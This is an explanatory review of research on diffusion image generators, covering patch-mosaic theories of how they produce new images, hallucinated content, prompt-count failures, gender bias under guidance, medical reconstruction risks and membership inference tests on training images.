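Their main illustration of blending comes from Ho and colleagues, who supplied photographs of two faces to the program, added noise to them, averaged the noisy versions and denoised the result into one convincing face. The experiment shows that a denoiser can blend two images it receives as input, but not that the network contains images to blend. The word "latent" adds to the confusion, because in that experiment the latents were noisy photographs, while in Stable Diffusion they are an autoencoder's compressed grids.

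*An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (Kamb and Ganguli, 2025) reports a better test. It works out how a denoiser could build new images from parts of its training images, then compares the prediction with what a trained network generates.

### A denoiser limited to patches

Their theory concerns convolutional networks, such as a U-Net without attention layers. A convolutional network slides the same small filters across the whole picture, so its estimate for a pixel depends only on a neighbourhood of that pixel (locality), and shifting the input shifts the output by the same amount (equivariance). A network with these restrictions can't compute the copying formula, which compares the whole noisy picture with every training image.

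Kamb and Ganguli therefore asked which denoiser has the lowest training loss among those that obey the restrictions. With equivariance alone, it is the copying formula for an enlarged training set, in which every image appears in every shifted position. Sampling then returns shifted training images. With locality alone, the formula works separately for each pixel. It compares the noisy patch around the pixel with the patch at the same place in every training image, and averages the centre pixels of those patches:

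estimate = w₁c₁ + … + wₘcₘ, where wᵢ is proportional to exp(−‖noisy patch − pᵢ‖² / 2σ²)

Here pᵢ is a training patch, cᵢ is its centre pixel, and the weights add up to 1. With both restrictions, the average covers patches from every position in every training image, or about 51 million patches for the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10.

Their simplest example is a training set of two images, one all black and one all white. If black is −1 and white is +1, the copying formula adds up all the noisy values in the picture, divides by σ² and takes the tanh. The result is the same for every pixel, so the picture ends up all black or all white. With patches of 3 by 3 pixels, each pixel's estimate uses the sum of only nine values. If that sum is 4.5 in one corner and −4.5 in another, the estimates at σ = 3 are 0.46 and −0.46, so the first corner moves towards white and the second towards black.

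At the end of sampling, every pixel is black or white and matches the majority colour of the 3-by-3 patch around it. Many pictures satisfy this rule, including any pattern of vertical stripes at least two pixels wide. Two training images are enough to produce almost five million such patterns when the picture is 32 pixels wide and its edges wrap around.

Kamb and Ganguli prove a general version of this result. If sampling converges, each pixel in the finished image has exactly the same value as the centre pixel of the training patch that most resembles the pixel's surroundings. They call such an image a locally consistent patch mosaic. Distant parts of the image can match different training images, and so can nearby pixels if their surroundings fit together.

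### Patches that shrink during sampling

To find out how large the patches should be, Kamb and Ganguli measured how strongly a trained network's estimate for the central pixel responds to each pixel of the input. The response covered a large area at high noise, but less than about five pixels across late in sampling. They therefore set the patch size for each noise level to match the network. Large patches determine the layout early on, and smaller ones fill in the detail later.

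Patch size is the only quantity fitted to the networks. It specifies how far away a pixel can be and still affect the estimate, but includes no information about what any image shows.

The edges of the picture also matter because convolutional networks usually surround it with zeros, which indicate how close a pixel is to the border. The formula accounts for this by comparing edge patches only with edge patches and corner patches only with corner patches. When Kamb and Ganguli removed this cue from networks trained on handwritten digits by wrapping the edges around, both the networks and the formula produced images that looked more like textures than digits.

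### Predicting individual images

Kamb and Ganguli trained two kinds of convolutional network on four collections of small pictures: handwritten digits, clothing, CIFAR-10 photographs and CelebA faces. They gave the formula and the trained network the same starting noise and compared the finished images using r², the share of the variation in one image's pixel values that the other accounts for. For the best-matched network on each collection, they report a median r² of 0.94 to 0.96. Their breakdown by network is slightly less favourable, with medians from 0.89 to 0.96, including 0.90 for both networks on CIFAR-10.

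This is strong evidence, because the formula predicts individual new images without any training. Networks trained on clothing sometimes produced trousers with three legs or tops with three arms, and the formula produced the same errors from the same noise. By the time the details form, each estimate depends on only a few pixels, so nothing coordinates the number of legs across the picture.

For CelebA faces, which version of the formula predicted better depended on the network. The faces all have their eyes and mouths in similar places, and the U-Net could take in the whole picture and work out where each pixel was. The version that compares patches only at the same location predicted the U-Net's faces better, with a median r² of 0.90. The ResNet could use at most a 17-by-17 patch of the 32-by-32 picture and made less structured faces, which the version that ignores location predicted better.

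Most large image generators also have attention layers, which let distant parts of a picture influence one another directly. Kamb and Ganguli compared their formula, unchanged, with a U-Net with attention that other researchers had trained on CIFAR-10. The median r² over 100 images fell to 0.77, while the copying formula scored 0.48. Some of the network's images were incoherent and close to the predicted mosaic, and others were coherent but hardly resembled it. In the largest group, the network seemed to have formed a recognisable object from the mosaic, often by smoothing the background and sharpening the foreground.

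*Towards a Mechanistic Explanation of Diffusion Model Generalization* also combines local denoisers and reports outputs that look like those of neural networks and have a lower squared error than those of earlier methods.

### When a patch gives away its source

The patch formula can also copy training images if the patches are large enough, because each patch then identifies a single training image and denoising amounts to finding it. Hunt and colleagues calculate when this happens for a broader family of formulas, which they call Bayesian information-restricted diffusion (BIRD) models. A BIRD model estimates each pixel from a limited view of the noisy picture, such as a patch, by averaging over the training images that could have produced that view.

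As with whole images, copying begins when the view carries more information than the logarithm of the number of training images. For 50,000 images, this limit is about 10.82 nats (15.6 bits). Below the limit, the remaining uncertainty is the limit minus the information in the view. A view that carries 8 nats leaves about 2.82 nats, as if the weight were still spread evenly over about 17 images (e^2.82).

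The limit allows larger patches at higher noise. Suppose that all colour values vary independently with spread s. A patch with m values then carries (m/2) · ln(1 + s²/σ²) nats. With 50,000 images of 32 by 32 pixels, the largest patches that avoid copying are:

| Noise level | Information per colour value | Largest safe patch |
|---|---|---|
| σ = s | 0.35 nats | 3 by 3 pixels |
| σ = 5s | 0.020 nats | 13 by 13 pixels |
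| σ = 12s | 0.0035 nats | The whole picture |

In photographs, neighbouring pixels repeat much of one another's information, so safe patches can be larger.

Patches also have to be large enough to denoise well. In one test at σ = 1, Hunt and colleagues denoised a training image and an unseen image using patches of different widths. Patches 5 pixels wide gave poor results on both images, while patches 15 pixels wide restored the training image perfectly but did badly on the unseen one. The best width for the unseen image was 7 pixels, close to the limit. Both the patch formula and networks early in training shrink their patches as the noise falls, so sampling stays near the point where copying would begin.

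This works for photographs because of how they vary at different scales. The neighbourhood needed for good denoising grows roughly in proportion to the noise, and so does the largest safe patch. If the two matched exactly, larger pictures wouldn't need more training images. For real photographs, the theory predicts that the logarithm of the number of images needed grows as the picture's width raised to a small power, typically 0.1 to 0.3.

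Suppose 50,000 images were just enough at a width of 32 pixels. At a width of 1,024, the theory would then require about 4 million images if the power is 0.1 but about 2 × 10¹³ if it is 0.3, so its prediction for large pictures is very uncertain. Hunt and colleagues saw little sign of this growth in their experiments. Even 2 × 10¹³ is tiny compared with the number of images the copying formula would require.

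### A good match that fades with training

Hunt and colleagues tested the patch formula on U-Nets with attention and on transformers, each trained on 10,000 images. They chose the patch sizes by how well the formula denoised held-out images, not by how well it matched the networks. This makes its agreement with the networks more convincing than the agreement Kamb and Ganguli found.

| Images | Transformer, 30 epochs | Transformer, 400 epochs | U-Net, 30 epochs | U-Net, 400 epochs |
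|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA faces | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Digits | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Clothing | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.92 |

The figures are median r². The match peaked after about 10 to 30 epochs and then slowly declined. Hunt and colleagues note that the images changed more than r² indicates, because it compares pixels and misses much of what a viewer notices. With further training, the images changed from patchworks to coherent objects that no longer followed the patch rule.

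These later images still hardly depended on which training images the network had seen, so the networks had not simply started copying them. They had learned relationships between distant parts of a picture that the patch formula leaves out. Hunt and colleagues acknowledge that their theory omits other effects of a network's design and training.

The theory of composition in *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (Favero, 2025) may describe part of what the networks learn later. It treats images and text as hierarchies in which small features combine into larger ones, and studies how diffusion models assemble features learned from examples into new data. In this model, the number of examples needed grows only as a power of the data's dimension. New images are still built from parts, but a part may be general, such as the shape of a wheel, and need not come from any one photograph.

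### Waves instead of patches

Kadkhodaie and colleagues describe a denoiser without using training patches at all. Close to a given noisy picture, their networks act almost like a filter that splits the picture into patterns, multiplies each by a factor and adds them up again. For a pattern of strength c in the clean image, the ideal factor is

c² / (c² + σ²)

At σ = 0.1, a pattern of strength 0.3 keeps 90% of its size, while one of strength 0.05, which is mostly noise, keeps 20%. The method works well if a few strong patterns capture most of the image.

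In a network trained on 100,000 faces, the patterns were waves running along the outlines of the face and across its smooth areas. The waves changed with each picture, and finer ones had smaller factors. Kadkhodaie and colleagues call these sets of waves geometry-adaptive harmonic bases. The theory suggests that training teaches the network a general way of separating image from noise, and that the patterns come from the noisy picture itself.

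The two accounts are compatible, since one describes how a network responds to small changes in its input and the other predicts its finished images. But the wave account is less precise. Kadkhodaie and colleagues don't define mathematically which waves a network prefers, and they only presume that these arise from how convolutions interact with the network's other operations. *On the Anisotropy of Score-Based Generative Models* (Floros, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Dragotti, 2026) cites later work suggesting that the account may not extend to transformers.

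Floros and colleagues study the biases that a network's design gives it before training. They trained the same transformer on identical spheres of data that lay along different directions in the space of possible outputs. Output quality differed consistently between the directions, so some of what a model does well depends on its architecture rather than its data.

### Locality in the photographs themselves

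Kamb and Ganguli attribute locality to the convolutional network, but *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics* (Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) attributes it mainly to the training images. The paper studies the best linear denoiser, which estimates each pixel as a weighted sum of the noisy pixels. This denoiser has no convolutions, and its weights depend only on how pixels vary together in the training images, yet it shows a similar locality.

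Suppose three pixels each have variance 1. The pixel to be estimated has a correlation of 0.9 with its neighbour, and a distant pixel has a correlation of 0.1 with both. The best linear weights are:

| Noise level | The pixel itself | Its neighbour | The distant pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 1 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| σ = 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.04 | under 0.001 |

The neighbouring pixel is almost as useful as the pixel itself at high noise but adds little at low noise. The neighbourhood therefore shrinks as sampling proceeds, as Kamb and Ganguli measured in trained networks.

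On specialised datasets, Lukoianov and colleagues found very different weights, which resembled the main ways whole images vary. They used this to build a formula that matched the score of a deep diffusion model better than earlier hand-designed ones. But Hunt and colleagues point out that setting the patch size from pairwise correlations fails on handwritten digits, whose structure these correlations capture poorly.

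The evidence suggests that both the images and the network's design lead denoisers to rely on neighbouring pixels. Hunt and colleagues' transformers can relate any two parts of a picture, but early in training they behaved much like the local formula, which suggests that the images matter. Those transformers also had convolutional layers at the input and output, however, which weakens this evidence. Kadkhodaie and colleagues' scrambled faces suggest that the network matters too. Scrambling only moves the correlations to distant places, so a denoiser shaped only by the data would still have worked well. Their U-Net didn't, so its design must also favour neighbouring pixels.

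### Which parts of the collage argument hold

Stable Diffusion does not store a compressed copy of every training image. Version 1.4 has fewer than six parameters per training image, which at four bytes each is about 22 bytes, roughly enough for a short phrase. If it had been trained on the five billion images that the artists allege, it would have less than one byte per image. No compression method could fit a recognisable copy of each picture into that space.

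The claim that training images are stored is true of the copying formula, which needs the whole training set to generate any image. The artists are also nearly right that a diffusion model's goal is to reconstruct its training images, since copying them would minimise the training loss. However, trained networks do not reach that minimum.

The patch formula can be described as retrieval because it searches all the training patches at each step of sampling. That description doesn't fit the network, which has only its weights, the same ones for every prompt. The agreement between the two shows that the network computes nearly the same averages, but it doesn't show that the network contains the patches. Similarly, a straight line fitted to a thousand points can give a good estimate of their average height at any position, even though it is defined by only two numbers.

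The claim that outputs are mixtures has more support. In Kamb and Ganguli's theory, each pixel of a finished image has the value of some training pixel, and small convolutional networks come close to this. The theory resembles Efros and Leung's 1999 method for extending a texture, such as a brick wall, by copying each new pixel from a place in the sample with similar surroundings. One could reasonably call that method a kind of collage.

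But averaging patches differs from cutting and pasting. A collage-maker pastes each piece unchanged, whereas the formula averages over many patches for most of the sampling process, and it selects each pixel's value separately. The patches at the end are only a few pixels wide. A piece of clear sky or smooth skin that small looks nearly the same in thousands of photographs, so it usually has no identifiable source.

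This also explains why networks trained on separate sets of faces can produce nearly the same new face. The output consists of small patches that any large set of faces contains, so both networks can learn them. If it were assembled from distinctive pieces of particular photographs, two networks with no photograph in common would produce different pictures. Hunt and colleagues confirmed this explanation by computing the patch formula itself from two separate sets, which gave similar images.

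Stable Diffusion's template copies, such as the sofa with changing wall art, come close to literal collages because they reuse large, recognisable pieces of an identifiable source. But they come mainly from photographs repeated many times in the training data, so they are weak evidence about ordinary outputs.

The patch theory is also weak evidence about ordinary outputs of Stable Diffusion. Researchers tested it on pictures of at most 64 by 64 pixels, without text prompts, whereas Stable Diffusion denoises latents, uses attention and follows prompts under guidance. In the closest tests, on networks with attention, the mosaic description was most accurate early in training and became less accurate as the images became more coherent.

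The artists' remaining premise is that all visual information in the system comes from the training images. This is broadly correct, although the network's design and the random starting noise also shape the result. But an output need not be a mixture of copies. Wang and colleagues' Gaussian formula takes all its information from the training images, yet it generates new faces without keeping any part of any individual photograph.

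## How far generated images can be trusted

People who use generated images to learn what a hand, a scientist or an organ looks like are treating them as evidence about the world. The images are reliable evidence only if what they show is possible and appears about as often as it does in reality. But a model learns the distribution of its training images, and photographs from the web are not a fair sample of the world, so a model can mislead people even if it has learned that distribution well.

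### Impossible images

Generated hands with six fingers are a well-known example of content that appears nowhere in the training data. Aithal, Maini and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation*, reproduced this kind of error with much simpler pictures. Each training picture had one column for a triangle, one for a square and one for a pentagon, and each shape appeared with a probability of one half. No training picture contained two shapes of the same kind, but about 5% of the trained model's images did. A model they trained on 5,000 clear photographs of hands against a white background also produced hands with missing or extra fingers, so poor training photographs can't be the whole explanation.

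Aithal and colleagues' explanation is mode interpolation, in which the network fills gaps between separate kinds of image. In the earlier example with training values −1 and +1, the best denoiser, tanh(x/σ²), is almost a step function at low noise. If a sample is at 0.05 when σ = 0.1, the best denoiser returns a value above 0.999, and the sample ends at +1. A network that has learned a gentler slope, such as tanh(5x), returns 0.24, and the sample ends at a value that no training example has.

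Aithal and colleagues tested this on single numbers in three narrow clusters around 1, 2 and 3. Some of the network's samples fell between neighbouring clusters, but fewer did so with more training data or wider gaps between the clusters. When they replaced the network's score with the exact one, no samples fell in between. The evidence for hands is less direct, because nobody can compute the exact score of photographs.

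Chen (2025) argues in *On the Interpolation Effect of Score Smoothing in Diffusion Models* that the same smoothing helps models make good new images. *Mitigating Diffusion Model Hallucinations with Dynamic Guidance* (2025) notes that some in-between images, such as new combinations of attributes, are wanted. When a model fills a gap between training images, the result is a new face if real faces exist in that gap. If no real images exist there, the result can be an error such as a six-fingered hand. The training images alone are often not enough to tell which is the case.

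Smoother scores gave more impossible samples in the cluster experiment, so Bhosale, Devulapally and colleagues (2026), in *Score-Control for Hallucination Reduction in Diffusion Models*, added a term to the training loss that penalises smoothness. They tested it on a pixel model and a latent model, using images of hands and two kinds of image that a program can check by rule.

| Share of images with errors | Pixel model | Pixel model, sharper score | Latent model | Latent model, sharper score |
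|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hands | 23% | 5% | 20% | 17% |
| Playing cards | 22% | 2% | 18% | 8% |
| Chess positions | 71% | 56% | 12% | 9% |

The error rate fell in every case, which supports the explanation. The size of the effect is less certain, since the ordinary pixel model had an error rate of 11% on hands in another of their comparisons. Because a sharper score also brings a network closer to the copying formula, Bhosale and colleagues checked whether the legal chess positions matched training positions. The share of new legal positions had risen.

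### Numbers in the prompt

An image can show something possible and still not be what the user asked for. In *Same Layout, Different Count*, Yue and Vance (2026) studied how five models with downloadable weights handle requests for a given number of everyday objects. Using deterministic samplers, they kept the starting noise the same and changed only the number requested. People who did not know the request counted the objects in 3,088 images.

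Exact counts are a poor test when the requested number is large. Someone who glances at a crowd of 25 will rarely guess exactly 25, but will usually guess higher than for a crowd of 12. Yue and Vance therefore generated pairs of images from the same noise, with a different number of objects requested for each, and measured how often the larger request produced more objects, leaving out ties. A model whose output didn't depend on the requested number would score about 50%. For comparison, they also simulated an estimator whose counts roughly track the requested number.

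| Model | Larger request gave more, 2–8 objects | Larger request gave more, 12–25 objects | Exact count, 12–30 objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | 90% | 47% | 0% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 80% | 57% | 4% |
| SDXL | 89% | 65% | 3% |
| FLUX.2 klein | 89% | 73% | 13% |
| Qwen-Image | 99% | 78% | 21% |
| Simulated loose estimator | 85–92% | 72–80% | 5–7% |

All five models follow requests for small numbers of objects. For requests above ten, FLUX.2 klein and Qwen-Image do about as well as the loose estimator, while FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3.5 mostly ignore the number. When asked for thirty objects, FLUX.1-dev typically drew one or two. The comparisons cover only 16 types of object, so the exact ranking is uncertain. SDXL did better on objects that the researchers had screened.

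The number in a prompt does reach the network, since Yue and Vance could tell from Stable Diffusion 3.5's encoded prompts which of two large numbers was greater in 89% of pairs. But changing a large number altered the count of objects in the image about as much as changing the random starting noise did, and in no consistent direction. Redrawing only the finest detail of that noise kept the layout and still changed the count two-thirds as much as redrawing all of it. Fine-tuning the model on 1,653 of its own images, with correct counts in the captions, did not make it follow large numbers, judging by people's counts of the objects.

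When Yue and Vance started the sampler from a noisy grid with the right number of objects, 59% of the images had the right count, compared with 4% from the prompt alone. The model can therefore generate the right number of objects, even a large one, if the noise already contains the layout, though image quality suffers. Users can at least check for a wrong count, because they know what number they asked for.

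### Wrong proportions

Distorted proportions are harder to notice because they don't show in a single image. Diffusion models don't necessarily distort proportions much by themselves. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025, *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models*) trained models on celebrity faces and fashion photographs, without prompts or guidance, and used a classifier to label the attributes of 10,000 generated images. The frequency of clear-cut attributes differed from that in real photographs by an average of 0.7 percentage points for faces and 1.0 for clothes. For attributes that vary by degree, the differences were 3.3 and 4.7 points. Part of this larger gap comes from the classifier, which has to split a continuous range in two, so a slight shift in the images changes many labels.

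With prompts and guidance, the gaps are much larger. In *Newer Is Not Fairer*, Gupta and Brown (2026) generated 8,000 images of people in 20 occupations with four versions of Stable Diffusion and compared them with US workforce statistics. The share of women in the images was too low by an average of 27 percentage points in version 1.5, 28 in version 2.1, 31 in SDXL and 20 in Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. Women make up 48% of the scientists in the statistics but between 1% and 18% of those in the images. A program labelled the genders, and Gupta and Brown checked only 50 of its labels. They disagreed with two, an error rate too low to produce gaps of 20 points.

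*Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* (2025) reports a smaller distortion over 75 professions. The image generators it tested showed stereotypically male jobs as about 12 points more male than US labour data, but stereotypically female jobs in roughly the right proportion. Gupta and Brown, by contrast, found men in 58% of the images for historically female occupations. The size of the distortion may depend on the system, though the two studies also used different occupations.

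Much of the bias comes from the training data. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz et al., 2025) used classifiers to label the perceived gender of nearly 200 million people in a web collection used to train image models. How often men and women appeared with particular words in the captions predicted 60–70% of the gender bias in Stable Diffusion and CLIP. A model that learned this collection perfectly would therefore still misrepresent the workforce. The remaining 30–40% does not necessarily come from the sampler, because the prediction is a simple linear fit to labels that contain errors.

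Rodriguez, Stromberg and colleagues (2025) found in *CORAL* that networks represent rare classes much like common ones, so generated images of rare classes take on features of the common ones and vary less. Both the imbalance between classes and the small number of rare examples contributed to this. Adding more pictures of common subjects may therefore make a model worse at rare ones.

### Guidance samples from a different distribution

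Even a model with the right proportions would lose them under guidance. In principle, a guidance scale of g gives each image x a probability proportional to

p(x with the prompt)^g · p(x without it)^(1 − g)

Guidance exaggerates whatever the prompt makes more likely, including stereotypes. Suppose men make up 60% of the people a model generates without a prompt (odds of 1.5 to 1) and 80% of those it generates for "a scientist" (4 to 1). If the pictures of men and women are otherwise alike, the formula at g = 3 gives odds of 4³/1.5², or about 28 to 1, so 97% of the scientists are men.

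Real samplers don't follow this formula either, because they combine the two distributions at each noise level, after the noise has blurred them. Suppose each image is a single value drawn from a Gaussian centred on zero, with a variance of 1 given the prompt and 4 without it. At g = 2 the formula describes a distribution with variance 0.57. Adding noise with σ = 1 raises the variance to 1.57, so the score at x should be −x/1.57, or −0.64x. The guided score is 2 · (−x/2) − (−x/5), or −0.8x, which pulls samples too strongly towards zero. *Conditional Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Gibbs-like Guidance* (2025) shows that the guided denoiser is not the correct denoiser for the intended distribution or for any other.

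*Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance* (Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) calculates exactly what guided samplers produce when the data form several clusters with the prompt and a single blurred cloud without it. Guidance moves each cluster further from the centre of the cloud, which exaggerates its features. It also favours images close to the one the sampler would make from a starting noise of exactly zero. This second effect has a limit, so some variety remains however strong the guidance is.

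They tested the prediction on a version of FLUX, using prompts that gave two outcomes about equally often without extra guidance, such as a subject facing left or right. They generated 512 images per prompt at each guidance scale. At higher scales, the outcome that matched the zero-noise image became more common, but the other did not disappear. Neither outcome was more typical of the prompt, so the sampler created the imbalance.

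Guidance can also distort individual images. Jiang and Ma (2026) note in *Analytic Distribution of Classifier-Free Guidance for Schedule Design* that strong guidance often oversaturates colours. Sampling at g = 1 is a better way to find out what proportions a model has learned, although the images will look worse and match the prompt less closely.

### Copies that look like generic pictures

When Yarkoni and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion for a blue T-shirt, they obtained a real person's face, where a user would expect a made-up picture. The image matches the prompt and passes the tests for impossible content because it shows something that exists. It misleads users because they take a particular person, sofa or poster to be typical or invented.

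The risk is highest where a model has few training examples. In *Contrastive Conditional-Unconditional Alignment for Long-tailed Diffusion Model*, a 2025 paper on rare classes, an ordinary diffusion model's images of those classes mostly clustered around the training images. For individual training images, the ten nearest matches among 1,000 generated images were nearly all alike. A user who asks for a rare object may therefore get the same few examples repeatedly and misjudge how much such objects normally vary.

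Searching the web for a generated image can reveal its source. Without a search, a user can generate many images from the same prompt with different random seeds and look for a picture that recurs, as Carlini and colleagues did. This can take more than 100 images, because a copy that makes up 2% of the outputs will appear at least twice in 100 only about 60% of the time.

### Filling in a medical scan

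A hospital can shorten a scan by recording less data and using a diffusion model, trained on earlier scans, to fill in the rest. The recorded data rule out many possible images, and the model selects from the others according to how common it has learned each to be. If it has learned those frequencies wrongly, the resulting image can lead to mistakes about the patient.

Suppose a small lesion appears in one of every 1,000 training scans, and a patient's incomplete data are 20 times as likely with the lesion as without it. The odds that the lesion is there are 20 to 999, a probability of about 2%, so a sampler that works perfectly would draw healthy tissue in 98% of its reconstructions. In a clinic where one patient in 20 has the lesion, the correct probability is 51%. The reconstructions would look equally convincing whether or not the training scans matched the clinic's patients, so a doctor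 could not see that the model was using the wrong frequency.

A model can also add a structure that the patient doesn't have. Networks that interpolate between kinds of image may combine features that never occur together in a body. Measuring these errors requires knowing the patient's actual anatomy. Bhosale and colleagues note that one method for reducing invented structures in medical images needs experts to outline the relevant regions first.

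### Synthetic training data

Developers also train models on generated images, and this can pass on errors and make those errors worse. Aithal and colleagues trained a model on the shape pictures, then trained each later model only on the output of the one before. The share of impossible pictures grew exponentially from about 5% in the first generation. In a similar experiment with points in 25 clusters, the clusters had almost merged into one by the twentieth generation. Discarding suspicious samples before each new round slowed the decline.

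Training on generated images can also improve a model if developers keep the real images and can check the new ones. Bhosale and colleagues started with 90,000 pictures of playing cards. In each round they generated 15,000 more, kept those that a program recognised as valid, added them to the training set and retrained the model from scratch. The error rate fell from 8.0% to 1.1% over six rounds. Some of the improvement may come from the larger training set. The method also depends on a program that can recognise a valid card, and no comparable program exists for most photographs.

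Developers most want synthetic images for subjects with few real ones, such as rare diseases. *Causal Disentanglement for Robust Long-tail Medical Image Generation* (2025) explains that medical image collections are unbalanced because some conditions are rare and scans are expensive. But for rare classes, diffusion models tend to repeat their training images or mix in features from common classes. A diagnostic program trained on these images could learn the signs of the wrong disease, so developers should test it on real images of the rare condition.

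### Why a sharp image proves little

The last sampling steps add fine detail to whatever layout the earlier steps produced, so an image with a serious error can look as sharp as a correct one. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Counting Hallucinations in Diffusion Models*, measured visual quality and correctness separately. They fine-tuned a latent diffusion model on 5,050 photographs of hands with five fingers. One program set aside generated hands that were too blurred or deformed to count, and another counted the fingers on the rest.

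Depending on the sampler, between 11% and 16% of generated hands were clear but had the wrong number of fingers. With one fast deterministic sampler, raising the number of steps from 25 to 100 cut the share of blurred or deformed hands from 18% to 11%, but the share with wrong counts rose from 13% to 15%. The original random sampler, with 1,000 steps, did best on both measures, but its share of wrong counts was still 11%.

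The FID also fails to capture wrong counts. It closely followed the share of blurred and deformed hands, but among the fast samplers, better FIDs tended to go with more wrong counts. When Fu and colleagues trained a model to generate an outline of the hand along with the picture, wrong counts fell from 16% to 10% at one setting, while the FID worsened from 23 to 32. Images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium showed similar trends when checked with the same programs.

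Some checks use the sampling process instead of the finished image. Aithal and colleagues tracked the model's prediction of the clean image over part of the sampling run and found that it settled down for correct images but kept changing for impossible ones. For hands, rejecting images whose predictions varied more than a set amount removed 80% of the wrong ones and kept 81% of the correct ones. If 15% of a batch were wrong, this filter would reduce that to about 4%, but it would also discard about a fifth of the good images. The test requires the model's intermediate predictions, which users of a closed service don't have.

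Generating several images from the same input shows which details the input does not determine. If a lesion appears in only some reconstructions of a scan, the recorded data do not establish whether it is there. Agreement between reconstructions is weaker evidence that a detail is real, because a model that has learned the wrong estimate of how often a feature occurs can make the same mistake every time. Bhosale and colleagues consider reliable measurement of invented content in photographs generally an open problem. In medical imaging, researchers can take complete scans, hide part of the data and compare the reconstruction with the original. The result applies only to patients similar to those tested, so a hospital would need to repeat the test on its own scans, including ones with rare conditions.

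## What a model reveals about the people in its training images

A model can reveal that a photograph was in its training set even if nobody can make the model reproduce it. This hardly matters for most photographs, but if a hospital trains a model only on scans of patients with one disease, anyone who can show that a person's scan was in the training set learns that person's diagnosis. *DIME* (Do and Alabi, 2026) traces this kind of inference to genetics, where Homer and colleagues showed that they could detect one person's DNA in a pooled sample by comparing the person's genes with the averages for the pool.

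### Detecting training images

Membership inference relies on models denoising their training images slightly better than unseen ones. The tester adds noise to a candidate image, has the model predict the noise, and measures the error. An error below a chosen threshold is a sign that the image was in the training set. A higher threshold finds more training images but also flags more unseen ones, so researchers often report the share of training images found when 1% of unseen images are wrongly flagged.

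Carlini and colleagues ran such a test on their small CIFAR-10 models in 2023. For each photograph, they checked whether the tested model's error better matched the errors of models that had trained on it or those of models that had not. They identified 71% of the training images at a false-positive rate of 1%, although they could extract only 2.5% of the dataset. The detection rate rose from 7% to nearly 100% as training improved the quality of the generated images.

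The photographs easiest to identify as training images looked unlike the rest of CIFAR-10, while the hardest to identify all had duplicates. Duplication makes an image easier to extract but harder to identify as a training image, because the model behaves the same way on both copies even if only one was in the training set.

A test with a false-positive rate of only 1% can still be wrong about most of the photographs it flags as training images. Suppose someone tests 100,000 photographs, of which 100 were in the training set. The test correctly flags 71 of these but also flags 999 others, so only about 7% of the flagged photographs are training images.

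A simple threshold has another weakness, because some images are easier to denoise than others. If a detailed training image has an error of 0.09 and a plain unseen one has 0.05, the threshold would pick the wrong image. *Difficulty Calibration Across Time for Membership Inference in Diffusion Models* (Joseph and Hoshen, 2026) corrects for this when a developer has fine-tuned a public model and the original is still available. If the original model's errors were 0.10 and 0.05, fine-tuning cut the first by 10% and left the second unchanged, which correctly identifies the first as the training image. With 20 denoiser runs per image, this test found 98.5% of the images used to fine-tune Stable Diffusion on a photograph collection, at a false-positive rate of 1%.

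Do and Alabi derived their test from the copying formula. At low noise, the formula returns a training image almost unchanged if the image has no close neighbours. For an unseen image, it returns a mixture of the nearest training images, which usually differs from the input. The test estimates this difference. It also estimates how far apart the training images in the mixture are, because an unseen image in a dense cluster can resemble the cluster's average by chance. On CIFAR-10, the test found up to three times as many training images as earlier tests at the same false-positive rate.

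### Why tests on large models disappoint

These results come from small or fine-tuned models, which are trained on each image many times. *Towards More Realistic Membership Inference Attacks on Large Diffusion Models* (2023) warned that tests on fine-tuned models could lead to false conclusions. Liang and You (2024), in *Real-World Benchmarks Make Membership Inference Attacks Fail on Diffusion Models*, estimate that Stable Diffusion 1.5 was trained on each of its 600 million images about once.

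They also found a flaw in how researchers had tested that model. Earlier studies took training images from LAION, the web collection, and unseen images from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. A test could succeed by telling the two collections apart. Liang and You trained an ordinary image classifier to do this without using the diffusion model. It correctly recognised 90% of the LAION images and mistook only 12% of the COCO images for LAION.

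When Liang and You took the unseen images from LAION as well, the AUC of three published tests fell from 0.59–0.76 to 0.51–0.54. AUC is the probability that a test ranks a random training image above a random unseen one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Tests that used the model's internal gradients found 67–70% of the training images but also flagged 27% of the unseen ones. Liang and You concluded that such tests are not reliable evidence in copyright cases. *Noise Aggregation Analysis Driven by Small-Noise Injection* (2025) still uses the older design, comparing LAION images with COCO images.

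Newer tests of whether an image was in the training set use captions. Cha, Murata and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Local Conditional Fit for Diffusion Model Membership Inference*, have the model predict the noise in an image with its own caption and then with several others. They calculate whether moving the original prediction slightly towards each alternative would reduce the error. This often helps for an unseen image, but there is less room for improvement with a training image because training has already fitted the prediction to that image and caption.

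Qi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Black-box Membership Inference Attacks on the Pre-training Data of Image-generation Models*, need only the pictures a model generates to test whether it trained on a particular image. They reword the image's caption in many ways, generate pictures from each version, and measure how closely the results resemble the original. If the model trained on the image, small changes to the caption should affect this resemblance less.

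| Test | Model | AUC | Training images found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joseph and Hoshen | Stable Diffusion 1.4, fine-tuned on COCO | 0.999 | 98.5% at 1% false positives |
| Cha and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 1.4, fine-tuned on COCO | 0.95 | 48% at 1% false positives |
| Cha and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 1.5, original training | 0.60 | 10% at 5% false positives |
| Qi and colleagues, own figures | Stable Diffusion 1.5, original training | 0.66 | 14% at 5% false positives |
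| Qi and colleagues' test, rerun by Cha and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 1.5, original training | 0.57 | 11% at 5% false positives |

The last three rows use unseen images from LAION. At these rates, if half of the candidates were training images, about a quarter to a third of those flagged as training images would be false positives.

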